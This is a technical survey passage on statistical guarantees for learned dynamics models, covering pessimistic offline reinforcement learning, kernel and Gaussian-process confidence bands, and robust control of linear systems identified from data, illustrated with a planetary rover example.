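For linear MDPs with known features, their theorem needs no coverage assumption. With probability at least 1 − δ, the interval φ·ŵ ± β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) is valid at every state-action pair and every step, with β of order dH. The interval is wide where data are missing. Suppose the rover has made 1,000 drives each on sand and gravel and none on rock, and λ = 1. The half-width is then 0.02β to 0.03β on a route with 1% rock and β on pure rock, where the lower bound on the probability of staying safe drops to zero.

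Coverage then determines only how good the resulting policy is. Its shortfall against the best policy π* is at most

2β Σ_h E_{π*}[√(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ)],

the sum of the interval widths along the path of the best policy. Gaps elsewhere in the log do no harm, so the learned policy can be better than the operators who produced the data, provided that they sometimes did the right thing. Jin, Yang and Wang also prove that this sum is unavoidable. For every algorithm there is a linear MDP and a dataset on which the expected ratio of the shortfall to the sum of the widths √(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ) is at least a constant. The upper and lower bounds differ by the factor β.

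The theorem requires compliance, which means that, given the recorded state and action, the next state in the log must follow the same distribution as in the real system. As with the ellipsoid, the operators' actions may depend on anything recorded earlier. Compliance fails if a driver sees ice that the rover's sensors miss and turns back. The log then contains only successful crossings of the slope, so the interval for crossing it is narrow and wrong.

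### Sets of models for learned features

When the features φ are learned, we cannot compute the width √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) because φ is uncertain. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) returns to an explicit set of models. One version of the set contains every candidate whose squared total variation distance from the maximum-likelihood fit, averaged over the logged pairs, is at most of order ln(|Φ||Ψ|/δ)/n. The other contains every candidate whose likelihood is close enough to the maximum. The paper's algorithm, CPPO, picks the policy with the highest worst-case value over the set.

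The threshold for the second version follows from the martingale argument above. For any candidate P, the likelihood ratio of P to P* is a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1. Ville's inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the log-likelihood of P* is within ln(|Φ||Ψ|/δ) of the maximum at every sample size. In the example with 10¹² candidates, the designer keeps every model whose log-likelihood is within 30.6 of the maximum.

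The choice between the likelihood set and the total variation set matters for rare failures. Suppose a model agrees with the best fit everywhere except at one spot, where it gives a 1% chance of falling and the best fit gives none. Each safe drive through the spot lowers the model's log-likelihood by about 0.01, so about 3,050 safe drives remove it from the likelihood set. In the total variation set, each drive adds only 0.01² = 10⁻⁴ to the sum, so removal takes on the order of 300,000 drives. An exact binomial bound for one event fixed in advance needs about 300. The likelihood set needs about ten times as many because it covers 10¹² candidates, but this increase is much smaller than the one caused by the regression radii of the earlier sections on rare events.

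Both sets satisfy the premise of the soundness argument if the classes contain the truth, so the robust value of a policy is a valid lower bound however poor the coverage is. As with known features, coverage affects how low the bound is. Because CPPO chooses the policy π̂ with the highest robust value, the true value of π̂ is at least the robust value of any other policy π. The shortfall against π is therefore at most the gap between the true value and the robust value of π. Uehara and Sun bound this gap by a constant times

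H² √(C ln(|Φ||Ψ|/δ) / n),

where H is the effective horizon of their discounted setting and C measures how well the data cover π. The bound holds for all policies π at once, even those whose actions depend on the whole history.

Papers measure coverage in several ways. In the table, q_π(s, a) is the share of time that policy π spends at the state-action pair (s, a), ρ(s, a) is that pair's share of the data, and G_π and G_ρ are the averages of φφᵀ under q_π and ρ.

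| Condition | Quantity that must be bounded | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Full coverage | The ratio q_π(s, a)/ρ(s, a), for all policies π | The data reach everything that any policy can reach |
| Partial coverage, by concentrability | The same ratio, for one good policy π | The data reach everything that π visits |
| Partial coverage, by model class | The largest ratio of E_π[TV(P, P*)²] to E_ρ[TV(P, P*)²] over candidates P | The data expose every candidate that is wrong where π goes |
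| Partial coverage, by relative condition number | The largest ratio xᵀG_πx / xᵀG_ρx over vectors x | The data reach every feature direction that π uses |

Concentrability suits problems with few states, but in large systems it is often infinite. A rover's camera never records exactly the same image twice, so no log covers the images from a new drive. The relative condition number can still be small. If half of the logged drives were on sand and half on gravel, and π always drives on sand, the relative condition number is 2. It reduces to concentrability when every state-action pair has its own feature.

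Uehara and Sun prove that in a low-rank MDP the relative condition number of the true features is enough, even though the learner does not know them. The factor C in the bound becomes the product of this number, the rank of G_ρ, and the largest ratio of π's probability of taking an action to the logged policy's. The action ratio appears for the same reason that FLAMBE depends on the number of actions. Features limit which states the system can reach, but the model is accurate for a particular action in those states only if the log contains that action often enough. With a relative condition number of 2, rank 3, an action ratio of 10 and H = 20, the shortfall drops to 1 after about 3 × 10⁸ transitions, ignoring constants.

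This condition can't be checked from the log because it involves the unknown true features. Computing the robust value doesn't require checking it, but does require minimising over all models in the set, which Uehara and Sun leave as an abstract optimisation problem. For practical use they propose posterior sampling, which repeatedly draws a model from a Bayesian posterior and improves the policy a little in that model. This method needs no explicit pessimism, but its guarantee holds on average over systems drawn from the prior, whereas a safety case concerns one particular system. Policies that must also withstand later changes in the transitions need their own coverage conditions, which are covered in the section on robust MDPs.

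### When only the values are linear

All of these results assume structure in the transitions. A weaker assumption is that only the value function of the policy being evaluated is linear in known features. A small example shows that evaluation can then take exponentially many samples, even when the data cover every feature direction.

At each step h the system is in one of two states, a_h or b_h. The only action leads from either state to b_{h+1}, and the only feature equals ½ at a_h and 1 at b_h. Testers have placed the system in a_h many times for every h and recorded the reward and the next state, but they have never recorded the reward at b_h. The relative condition number is 1/(½)² = 4 at every step, so coverage in feature space is good.

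The designer wants to know the expected total reward from b₁, and there are two possibilities:

- In the first system, no state pays anything. All values are 0.
- In the second, b_h pays 2^−h for h < H, and b_H pays 2^−(H−1). The states a_h pay nothing for h < H, and a_H pays 1 with probability 2^−H.

In the second system, the value is 2^−(h−1) at b_h and half of that at a_h, so it is linear in the feature at every step. The value at b₁ is 1, against 0 in the first system. The logs of the two systems differ only if a recorded visit to a_H gives a reward of 1, and the chance of this in n visits is at most n/2^H. With H = 20 and 10,000 visits, the chance is below 1%. At H = 50, any algorithm needs about 10¹⁵ visits for a reliable answer, because the data are otherwise identical.

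The example drops the assumption that transitions and rewards are linear. In a linear MDP with this feature, zero reward at a_h would imply zero reward at b_h. Also, a_h could not lead to b_{h+1} with certainty, because the probability of moving from b_h to b_{h+1} would then have to be 2.

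## Kernel and Gaussian-process models of nonlinear dynamics

How far a rover slides on a slope depends on the gradient, its speed and its steering. This dependence may be smooth but not linear in any short list of features an engineer could write down. Kernel models keep the linear form but allow infinitely many features, and they limit the data needed for learning by assuming that the unknown function is smooth.

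### Regression with infinitely many features

The designer chooses a kernel function k(z, z′), which measures how similar two inputs are. Here z = (s, a) is a state-action pair described by D numbers. A common choice is the squared-exponential function exp(−‖z − z′‖²/(2ℓ²)), whose length-scale ℓ sets the distance over which the modelled function can change appreciably. Under mild conditions, Mercer's theorem splits k into a sum,

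k(z, z′) = Σⱼ ρⱼψⱼ(z)ψⱼ(z′), with ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0,

so k(z, z′) is the inner product of two feature vectors φ(z) and φ(z′) with entries √ρⱼ·ψⱼ. The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of k contains every function f(z) = w·φ(z) whose weight vector w has finite length, and that length is the norm ‖f‖ of the function. Features with small ρⱼ need large weights to have any effect. They are usually the ones that vary quickly, so a wiggly function has a large norm.

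Ridge regression on these features needs only their inner products. Let K be the n × n matrix of similarities between the recorded inputs, and kₙ(z) the vector of their similarities to a new input z. Then

μₙ(z) = kₙ(z)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y and σₙ²(z) = k(z, z) − kₙ(z)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹kₙ(z),

where μₙ(z) is the ridge prediction φ(z)·θ̂ and σₙ²(z) equals λφᵀΛ⁻¹φ.

The same two formulas give the posterior mean and variance in Gaussian process regression. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal, here with covariances k. The posterior intervals are correct on average over functions drawn from the process, not for one fixed f, as with the guarantee for posterior sampling in the previous section. This setting hardly overlaps with that of a fixed f in the RKHS, because a function drawn from the process almost surely lies outside the RKHS, as Pavlovic,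 Vakili and Zhao (2026) note in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*.

The confidence ellipsoid extends to the kernel case. Its proof averages over a random vector u that enters only through the numbers u·φᵢ, and with infinitely many features these are the values of a Gaussian process with covariance k/λ. The ratio det(Λ)/λᵈ becomes det(I + K/λ), which is finite. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all z and n,

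|f(z) − μₙ(z)| ≤ β·σₙ(z), where β = B + (R/√λ)·√(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)),

and B is an upper bound on ‖f‖.

The information gain γₙ is the maximum of ½ ln det(I + K/λ) over all choices of n inputs. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2018), in *Online Learning in Kernelized Markov Decision Processes*, define it as the maximum mutual information between n noisy observations and a function drawn from the Gaussian process. γₙ replaces d ln n in β and in the bound on the sum of squared widths.

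γₙ is roughly the number of features with ρⱼ above λ/n, which are the ones that n observations can resolve. It grows like D ln n for a linear kernel and like (ln n)^D for the squared-exponential kernel, up to smaller factors. For Matérn kernels with smoothness parameter ν, ρⱼ falls like j^−(2ν/D+1), according to Pavlovic and colleagues. About n^{D/(2ν+D)} of these values exceed λ/n, so γₙ grows at that rate, up to logarithmic factors.

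A verifier who already has the data can use the determinant computed from it instead of γₙ. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, recommend this for control because γₙ, the worst case over all inputs, is hard to evaluate and tends to give very wide bands. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) also uses the determinant, for predictive control, and adds an allowance for keeping only finitely many features.

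The theorem printed by Fiedler and colleagues omits the factor 1/√λ, which makes the band too narrow when λ is below 1. Suppose a tester takes 100 readings at one position, with noise of standard deviation 1, λ = 10⁻⁴, k(z, z) = B = 1 and δ = 0.05. The printed band has a half-width of about 0.004, although the average of 100 readings is typically off by 0.1. With the factor included, the half-width is about 0.45.

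### Smooth densities or smooth means

The RKHS assumption can apply to the transition density or to the mean next state. In the density version, P(s′ | s, a) lies in the RKHS as a function of (s, a) for every s′, with norm at most some B_P. *Minimax Regret for Sobolev Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) describes this as an RKHS analogue of the linear MDP. As in the linear MDP, a learner can estimate values by backward regression, but the assumption does not restrict how the density varies with s′. The section on linear MDPs gave two distributions that a learner could not tell apart from a million samples. Both satisfy the assumption for moderate B_P, because their densities are at most 2 and do not depend on (s, a).

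In the mean version, the next state is s′ = f(s, a) + ε, where each coordinate of f lies in the RKHS and the noise ε has a known distribution, usually normal with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Since the noise distribution is known, a band around f defines a set of complete transition kernels, and the soundness argument applies to any safety property, including one chosen after seeing the data.

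This requires the noise to have the same shape everywhere. Suppose that on loose scree the rover advances 1 m in 99% of attempts and slides back 10 m in the rest, so its mean displacement is 0.89 m. A model with this mean and normal noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm assigns almost no probability to a slide of several metres. More data would not correct this error, because the true transition kernel is outside the model class. *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) leaves the more general case, in which the noise enters inside f, to future work.

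### Converting mean error to total variation

Consider two normal distributions with the same noise scale σ whose means differ by a vector Δ. The event that separates them best is the half-space on one side of the midpoint between the means. One distribution gives it probability Φ(‖Δ‖/2σ) and the other 1 − Φ(‖Δ‖/2σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Therefore

TV = 2Φ(‖Δ‖/2σ) − 1,

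which is about 0.4‖Δ‖/σ for small errors. An error of half a noise scale gives a total variation distance of about 0.20 per step. The simulation lemma then adds up to 3.9 over twenty steps, which is uninformative.

The simulation lemma is loose for normal noise. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is ‖Δ‖²/(2σ²), and divergences add up along a run. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by the square root of half the divergence. If the error is at most ε noise scales everywhere, the total variation between the distributions of H-step runs is therefore at most ½ε√H, while the lemma gives about 0.4εH. Keeping the loss of safety probability over twenty steps to at most 0.1 requires ε of at most about 0.045 by the first bound and 0.0125 by the lemma.

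Kakade and colleagues prove a version that is even sharper when failures are rare. It bounds the gap between true and predicted cost by a quantity proportional to the square root of the second moment of the total cost. If the cost is 1 for the first entry into an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, the second moment is the true failure probability p, and the gap is at most Hε√p. For example, if the model predicts a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ over twenty steps and ε is 0.001, then p is at most about 6 × 10⁻⁴, whereas the Pinsker bound gives 2.3 × 10⁻³.

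A fixed error in centimetres matters more for a precise robot, because its noise scale is smaller. But the same noise also limits the regression, so the two effects nearly cancel. With λ = σ²/B², which corresponds to the choice of Kakade and colleagues, the half-width of the band becomes

σ·(1 + √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)))·√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ),

and its ratio to σ depends on σ only through the determinant.

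Suppose ten features of length at most 1 describe a rover with four state coordinates, and each coordinate of f has norm at most 10σ. With δ = 0.05 and a million transitions spread evenly over the feature directions, the estimated mean is within 0.09σ of the true mean everywhere. The total variation error is then at most 0.035 per step, and the loss over twenty steps is at most about 0.2 for every policy and every safety property. A linear MDP with ten features and a million states needed about 1.4 × 10⁹ samples for an error of 0.05 per step.

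The cancellation fails if the noise is in the sensors and the dynamics are deterministic, because any non-zero error in the predicted state then gives a total variation distance of 1. Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) treat this case in *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*. They enlarge or shrink the regions of interest by the width of the band, then pass the result to a model checker.

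### Two algorithms that use the bands

Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, had already studied transitions written as a mean plus noise. Their regret bound depends on the eluder dimension, the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which the function's values at earlier inputs never determine its value at the next. Chowdhury and Gopalan point out that this number can be infinite for an RKHS and use information gain instead.

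Their algorithm, GP-UCRL, keeps every MDP whose mean reward and mean transition function lie inside the bands, and in each episode follows the optimal policy of the MDP with the highest optimal value. For short episodes, its regret over T steps is of order (γ_R + γ_P)√T up to logarithms, where γ_R and γ_P are the information gains for rewards and transitions. The analysis assumes that moving the mean of the next state by Δ changes the best achievable future reward by at most L‖Δ‖, for a known L. For rewards that total between 0 and 1 and normal noise with standard deviation σ, the total variation formula gives L ≈ 0.4/σ. The assumption is hard to justify when the noise distribution is unknown, and Chowdhury and Gopalan describe it as essentially equivalent to knowing that distribution.

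Kakade and colleagues' algorithm LC³ applies the same optimism to a confidence ball for the unknown matrix W in the model s′ = Wφ(s, a) + ε. With d features, m state coordinates and costs between 0 and 1 per step, its regret over T episodes of H steps is at most of order √(d(d + m)H³T), up to logarithmic factors, if d + m is at least H. With infinitely many features, the bound depends on information gain instead of d.

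Searching the ball for the most favourable model is NP-hard in general, so the theorem assumes a subroutine that does it. The experiments instead plan with one model drawn at random from a rescaled posterior, so they test the regression and the features but not the confidence sets.

The method's performance depended heavily on the choice of features. With random features, it ranked first or second among eleven algorithms on five simple control tasks and seventh on a hopping robot, whose foot repeatedly strikes the ground. In a harder task, where a simulated arm and hand with 33 degrees of freedom had to lift an object of unknown properties, the method made no progress with random features. Kakade and colleagues then used the predictions of six physics simulators, set up with different guesses about the object, as features, and the hand succeeded within ten attempts. This model resembles a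 linear mixture, but it mixes predicted means instead of whole distributions.

### The return of the input dimension

Over n observations, σₙ at the visited inputs is typically of order √(γₙ/n) for fixed λ, and β is of order √γₙ, so the band's width is of order γₙ/√n. For a Matérn kernel, the width is of order n^{D/(2ν+D) − 1/2}, which shrinks only if D < 2ν.

With ν = 5/2, a common choice, and D = 4, the width falls like n^{−1/18}, so halving it takes about 260,000 times as much data. A rover with four state coordinates and two controls has D = 6, so the computed width grows as data are added. The squared-exponential function avoids this growth in theory, but (ln n)⁶ stays above √n until n reaches about 10²⁰.

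Much of this is an artefact of keeping λ fixed. The half-width can also be written as

(B√λ + R√(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)))·√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ).

A larger λ suppresses the features that the data cannot resolve, which reduces the determinant, but it increases the term B√λ. Setting λ in advance to about n^{D/(2ν+2D)} balances the two terms, and the width then falls like n^{−ν/(2ν+2D)} for every ν > 0. For ν = 5/2, halving the width takes about 37 times as much data when D = 4 and 110 times as much when D = 6, compared with about four times as much for a model with finitely many features.

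In the density version, as in a linear MDP, the analysis also needs a covering argument for the learner's data-dependent value functions. Pavlovic and colleagues explain that the logarithm of the covering number grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes in a linear MDP, but polynomially for an RKHS. Yang and colleagues (2020) gave the first analysis of this setting. For Matérn functions with D ≥ 2ν, their regret bound grows at least linearly, so it does not guarantee learning.

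Vakili and Olkhovskaya (2023) claimed a better rate, but Maran and colleagues (2024) found a gap in the proof. The proof covers the value functions only within one region of the state space, while the regression evaluates them at next states that may lie outside it. Maran and colleagues also proved sublinear regret for every ν, but nobody has shown that their algorithm can run in polynomial time.

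Hu and Simchi-Levi then determined the best possible rate over T episodes for Sobolev-type kernel functions, which include the Matérn family. With D_S state and D_A action coordinates, the exponent of T is the larger of

(ν + D_A)/(2ν + D_A) and (ν + D_A + 3D_S/2)/(2ν + D_A + 2D_S).

These two terms correspond to the difficulty of choosing actions and of learning across states. The table gives the rates at ν = 5/2 for a rover with four state and two action coordinates, so D = 6.

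| Analysis | Exponent of T in the regret | For the rover | Data to halve the average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | (ν + 3D/2)/(2ν + D) | 1.05 | No amount suffices |
| Maran and colleagues | (ν + 2D)/(2ν + 2D) | 0.85 | About 110 times as much |
| Hu and Simchi-Levi | The larger of the two terms above | 0.70 | About 10 times as much |

The optimal exponent is lower than it would be if the learner could test any point of the D-dimensional input space. The learner chooses only the actions, and because the transition density is bounded, the next states cannot all fall in a tiny region. For a fixed ν and a fixed number of action coordinates, the term for learning across states approaches 3/4 as the number of state coordinates grows, but adding action coordinates pushes the exponent towards 1.

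For a real machine, the factor in front of T matters as much as the exponent. It grows polynomially with B_P, which is at least the maximum transition density. If the state has four coordinates, each between 0 and 1, and the next state always lands in a cell of side 0.01, the maximum density is at least 10⁸, and therefore so is B_P.

### The unknown norm

All these bands require an upper bound B on ‖f‖. With d features, data that cover every direction constrain the whole weight vector, but with infinitely many features, some directions always remain unexplored.

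Let g be a function in the RKHS that is zero at every tested input and equals h at some point between them. The systems f and f + g produce data with the same distribution, however often testers repeat the measurements. Suppose a procedure uses the data to compute a finite upper bound on the true system's RKHS norm, and the bound is usually correct when the true system is f. If h is large enough, the bound is usually wrong when the true system is f + g.

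Such a bump can have a moderate norm. Suppose testers measure every 10 cm and the kernel is Matérn with ν = ½ and ℓ = 1 m, which in one dimension is exp(−|z − z′|/ℓ). A function that is zero at every test point and 1 halfway between two of them can then have a norm of about 4.5. A designer who assumes B = 3 rules out this crack in the ground without any evidence, whereas B = 10 would allow it.

Fiedler and colleagues say that control engineers often instead pick a constant β that works in trials. They object that this loses every guarantee derived from the theorem, and that nobody knows how to derive such a constant from physical properties. By contrast, B, R and δ each have a clear meaning. Fiedler and colleagues suggest using domain knowledge to choose B and leave a systematic method to future work.

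Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2022) similarly criticize approximated RKHS constants and derive formal bounds for them in *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression*. The argument about f + g implies that any such bound on the norm requires a further assumption about f, such as a limit on how fast it varies.

The norm also depends on the kernel, which the designer may get wrong. If the true f has a longer length-scale than the designer assumes, it still belongs to the RKHS, but its norm can be larger. For squared-exponential kernels in D dimensions, the norm of the same f can grow by a factor of up to (ℓ_true/ℓ_used)^{D/2}, and B has to grow with it. With a true length-scale of 0.5 and an assumed one of 0.2, this factor is 1.6 for D = 1 and 16 for D = 6. Fiedler and colleagues' conclusion that their theorem holds unchanged in this case therefore needs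 a correction.

Assuming too long a length-scale is more dangerous. Fiedler and colleagues generated 50 functions with length-scale 0.2 and fitted them with 0.5, using 10,000 simulated datasets for each. The band failed more often than it should for 2 of the 50 functions at δ = 0.1 and for 13 at δ = 0.0001. They found no such failures when they generated the functions in the usual way, as random combinations of the kernel function centred at different points. A designer who validates a band only on functions of that kind could miss the problem.

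They also prove a theorem that allows for a wrong kernel function, provided the designer can bound its largest difference from the right one. In the same experiment, this wider band contained the true function every time. Its average width was about 95, although the functions, with a norm of 2, cannot exceed 2 in absolute value.

Engineers usually fit the length-scale to the same data they use for the regression. Fiedler and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly cover this, and call the treatment of fitted length-scales an important open question. The same difficulty arises for kernels built from neural networks.

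## Identifying linear dynamical systems and controlling them robustly

Near its normal operating point, a machine often behaves approximately like a linear dynamical system,

x′ = Ax + Bu + w,

where x is a vector of n state variables, u is a vector of m control inputs, w is random noise, and the matrices A and B are unknown. This is the mean version of the previous section's model, with the state and the input themselves as features. The unknowns are the n(n + m) entries of A and B, or 24 numbers for a rover with four state variables and two controls.

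A linear dynamical system is not a linear MDP, because only the mean of its next state is linear in the features, while a linear MDP requires the probability of every event to be linear in them. Suppose a cart's position follows x′ = x + w, where the noise w has standard deviation 0.1. From position 0, the cart's next position is close to 0. In a linear MDP with features (1, x), the next-state distribution from 0 would have to be an equal mixture of the distributions from −1 and 1, so the cart would jump to somewhere near −1 or 1.

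If the designer knows the noise distribution, a confidence set for A and B defines a set of transition kernels, as in the previous section. But the total variation distance between two such kernels grows with the state, because an error Δ in A shifts the predicted mean by Δx. Adding up these errors, as the simulation lemma does, gives no useful bound for a system that has to run indefinitely. Control theory instead relies on feedback, which can correct the effects of past errors before they build up.

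### Coarse-ID control

Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, turned this idea into a guarantee for a controller learned from finite data. Each step has cost xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where the designer chooses the positive definite matrices Q and R, and the goal is a low average cost over an infinite run. When A and B are known, the best controller is u = K★x, for a fixed matrix K★ that engineers can compute exactly. When they are unknown, the paper's method, Coarse-ID control, estimates a rough model, bounds its error, and designs a controller that works for every system within the bound.

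To estimate the model, the engineer runs N experiments of T steps each, starting from x = 0 and applying random normal inputs, and fits A and B by least squares. The analysis uses only the last transition of each experiment, so that the data points are independent. Let σ_w and σ_u be the standard deviations of the noise and the inputs, and let ‖·‖ be the spectral norm of a matrix, the largest factor by which it lengthens a vector. If N is at least 8(n + m) + 16 ln(4/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ

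‖B̂ − B‖ ≤ (16σ_w/σ_u) · √((n + 2m) ln(36/δ) / N),

and the same bound holds for A with √λ_G in place of σ_u. Here λ_G is the variance of the final state in the direction that the inputs and the noise excite least.

The value of λ_G depends on the unknown system, and the constant 16 is large. Dean and colleagues therefore also give a bound that uses the recorded data. Write z = (x, u) and S = Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every z satisfies

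‖(Â − A)x + (B̂ − B)u‖ ≤ σ_w(√(n + m) + √n + √(2 ln(1/δ))) · √(zᵀS⁻¹z).

This bound has the same form as the interval from a confidence ellipsoid, but it covers the error in all n coordinates of the prediction together. It has no ln N term because the data points are independent.

### Finding a controller for every system in the set

The control design uses System Level Synthesis, a framework by Wang, Matni and Doyle. Under a controller u = Kx, a disturbance w changes the state k steps later by Φ_x(k)w and the input by Φ_u(k)w, where Φ_x(k) = (A + BK)^{k−1} and Φ_u(k) = KΦ_x(k). These response matrices satisfy

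Φ_x(1) = I and Φ_x(k + 1) = AΦ_x(k) + BΦ_u(k).

The responses are complicated functions of K, but the constraints on them are linear. System Level Synthesis therefore searches over the responses and then computes the controller from them. Any responses that satisfy the constraints and decay to zero over time can be produced by some controller, which may use past states as well as the current one.

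The engineer has to plan with the estimates Â and B̂. On the true system, the model's error acts as an extra disturbance, (A − Â)x + (B − B̂)u, at every step. The controller responds to this disturbance, which changes x and u and so produces a further error. We measure the size of a sequence of disturbances by the square root of its summed squares. If each pass through this loop multiplies the size of the error by at most γ < 1, the total disturbance is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) times the original. The controller then stabilises the true system, and the square root of its average cost is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the value the estimated model predicts.

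Dean and colleagues use the bounds ‖Â − A‖ ≤ ε_A and ‖B̂ − B‖ ≤ ε_B to derive an upper bound on the loop factor that is convex in the responses. They minimise the predicted cost while keeping this upper bound at most γ, and repeat this for different values of γ. The exact problem has infinitely many unknowns, so in practice they cut the responses off after a fixed number of steps or allow only controllers of the form u = Kx. Both approximations keep the guarantee because any solution that satisfies the constraint, even a suboptimal one, stabilises all systems within the error bounds.

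### What the cost guarantee requires

Let J be the square root of the learned controller's average cost on the true system, and J★ the lowest possible value. Let M be the largest factor by which the true system under K★ amplifies a sequence of disturbances into the state. Dean and colleagues prove that

(J − J★)/J★ ≤ 5(ε_A + ε_B‖K★‖)M,

provided that the right-hand side is at most 1. Together with the estimation bound, this means that the relative loss shrinks like √((n + m) ln(1/δ)/N). An engineer can't evaluate the right-hand side, because K★ and M depend on the true system. But the predicted value divided by 1 − γ is computable, and it bounds J whenever ε_A and ε_B are valid.

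The paper's test system has three state variables and three inputs. A has 1.01 on the diagonal and 0.01 between neighbouring variables, B is the identity, Q is 0.001 times the identity, R is the identity, and both standard deviations are 1. Without control, the state slowly drifts away from zero. Solving the problem with A and B known gives ‖K★‖ ≈ 0.063 and M ≈ 32, so the theorem applies once ε_A + 0.063ε_B is below about 0.0063. For six-step experiments and δ = 0.05, the first estimation formula guarantees this condition after about 48 million experiments, and the data-dependent bound guarantees it after about 160,000. Even then, J may be twice J★, so the average cost may be four times the optimum.

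Stability alone is much cheaper to certify. The controller K = −B̂⁻¹Â would bring the estimated system back to zero in one step. On the true system it gives

A + BK = −[(Â − A) + (B̂ − B)K],

which is a stable matrix if ε_A + ε_B‖K‖ < 1. Since ‖K‖ is about 1, the first formula requires about 26,000 experiments for this, and the data-dependent bound a few hundred. This controller's average cost is about 22 times the optimum, because it uses large inputs to cancel every small deviation.

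### What the experiments tested

Dean and colleagues simulated this system with six-step experiments, repeating the whole identification 100 times for each N. They used all the transitions. To estimate the errors, they simulated new data from the fitted model 2,000 times, refitted the model each time and took the 95th percentile of the resulting errors. For large N, these bootstrap estimates were about twice the true errors.

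The nominal controller treats the estimates as exact. After 60 experiments, it stabilised the true system in only about 80 of the 100 repetitions, with no warning of failure in the other 20. When the errors are too large, the robust method reports that it can't find a controller. Nominal controllers that did stabilise the system often had lower costs than the robust ones. Fixing γ at 0.999, which demands little more than stability, gave controllers that performed nearly ten times better than those with the γ that minimised the cost bound.

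These results support the method but not the certificate, because nobody has proved that the bootstrap's error estimates are valid upper bounds here. The first formula doesn't apply with 60 experiments, since it needs at least 119 for this system. Dean and colleagues recommend the proven bounds for mission-critical systems, though they report that in other simulations these bounds would be orders of magnitude larger than the true errors.

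Later theory explains why nominal control performs well when it works. *Sample Complexity of the Robust LQG Regulator with Coprime Factors Uncertainty* (Zhang, Ukil and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2019 result of Mania and colleagues that the nominal controller's cost approaches the optimum faster as the model error shrinks, but only under a stricter limit on the error. In online control, where performance lost during exploration counts against the learner, *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) reports that nominal control achieves the optimal regret of order √T, compared with T^{2/3} for the robust adaptive method that Dean's group published in 2018. An engineer can combine the two approaches by computing the nominal controller and then checking that its loop factor is below 1 for all systems within the error bounds.

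### Learning from a single run

Returning a machine to x = 0 hundreds of times is often impractical, and using one transition per experiment wastes most of the data. The self-normalised ellipsoid allows for dependent data, so it is valid for a single long run. Applying it to each coordinate of x′ separately, with δ/n for each, gives a confidence set after the run but doesn't predict how long the run has to be.

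The traditional way to answer that question is to treat observations as independent once they are far enough apart in time. This spacing, the mixing time, grows like 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. Bounds of this kind get worse as ρ approaches 1. Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Without Mixing*, prove that the opposite is true of the actual error. For a system without inputs, with ρ ≤ 1 and equally strong normal noise in all directions, least squares on a run of T steps satisfies

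‖Â − A‖ ≤ C · √((n ln(n/δ) + ln det(Γ_TΓ_k⁻¹)) / (T·λ_min(Γ_k)))

with probability at least 1 − δ, where Γ_k = Σ Aˢ(Aˢ)ᵀ over s = 0, …, k − 1 and C is a constant. The block length k can be at most a constant times T divided by the numerator.

For noise of variance 1, Γ_k is the covariance matrix of the state after k steps. When the effect of past noise fades slowly, more noise accumulates, so the states are larger and A is easier to estimate. The proof divides the run into blocks and relies on the noise moving the state in every direction within each block, whatever the block's starting state. The noise level cancels out because it scales the states and the errors equally.

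With one state variable, x′ = ax + w, the typical error in estimating a is about √((1 − a²)/T). After 1,000 steps this is 0.032 for a = 0 and 0.0045 for a = 0.99, although the effect of past states lasts about a hundred times as long in the second system. The error falls like 1/T near a = 1 and exponentially in T for a > 1. *Long-Context Linear System Identification* (2024) proves a similar result for systems whose next state depends on several earlier states, with constants that do not grow with the mixing time.

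However, slow forgetting makes control harder, because errors persist longer and M is larger. Dean and colleagues conclude from their bound that heavily damped systems are easy to control but hard to estimate, while unstable systems are hard to control but easy to estimate.

### Systems that take exponentially many samples

These estimation results assume noise that reaches every state variable directly. In many machines, a motor drives one part, which drives the next, and so on, so noise at the motor reaches the later parts only indirectly. Tsiamis and Pappas (2021), in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn*, prove that for some classes of such systems, any estimation method needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the state dimension n in the worst case.

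In their simulated example, the input and the noise act only on the last of n state variables, and every other variable moves to the average of its own value and the next variable's:

xᵢ′ = ½xᵢ + ½xᵢ₊₁ for i < n, and xₙ′ = ½xₙ + u + w.

The first n − 1 equations contain no noise, so a few observations determine them exactly. The last equation is harder to learn because the learner has to establish that xₙ′ does not depend on x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, which are hard to tell apart because they are successively smoothed copies of the same signal. In a long run with random inputs, the part of x₁ that the other variables do not predict has a variance proportional to (4/9)^{n−1}. The data needed to estimate the coefficient of x₁ to a given accuracy therefore grow by a factor of 2.25 with each added variable. Ten variables need about 1,500 times as much data as one, and twenty need about five million times as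 much.

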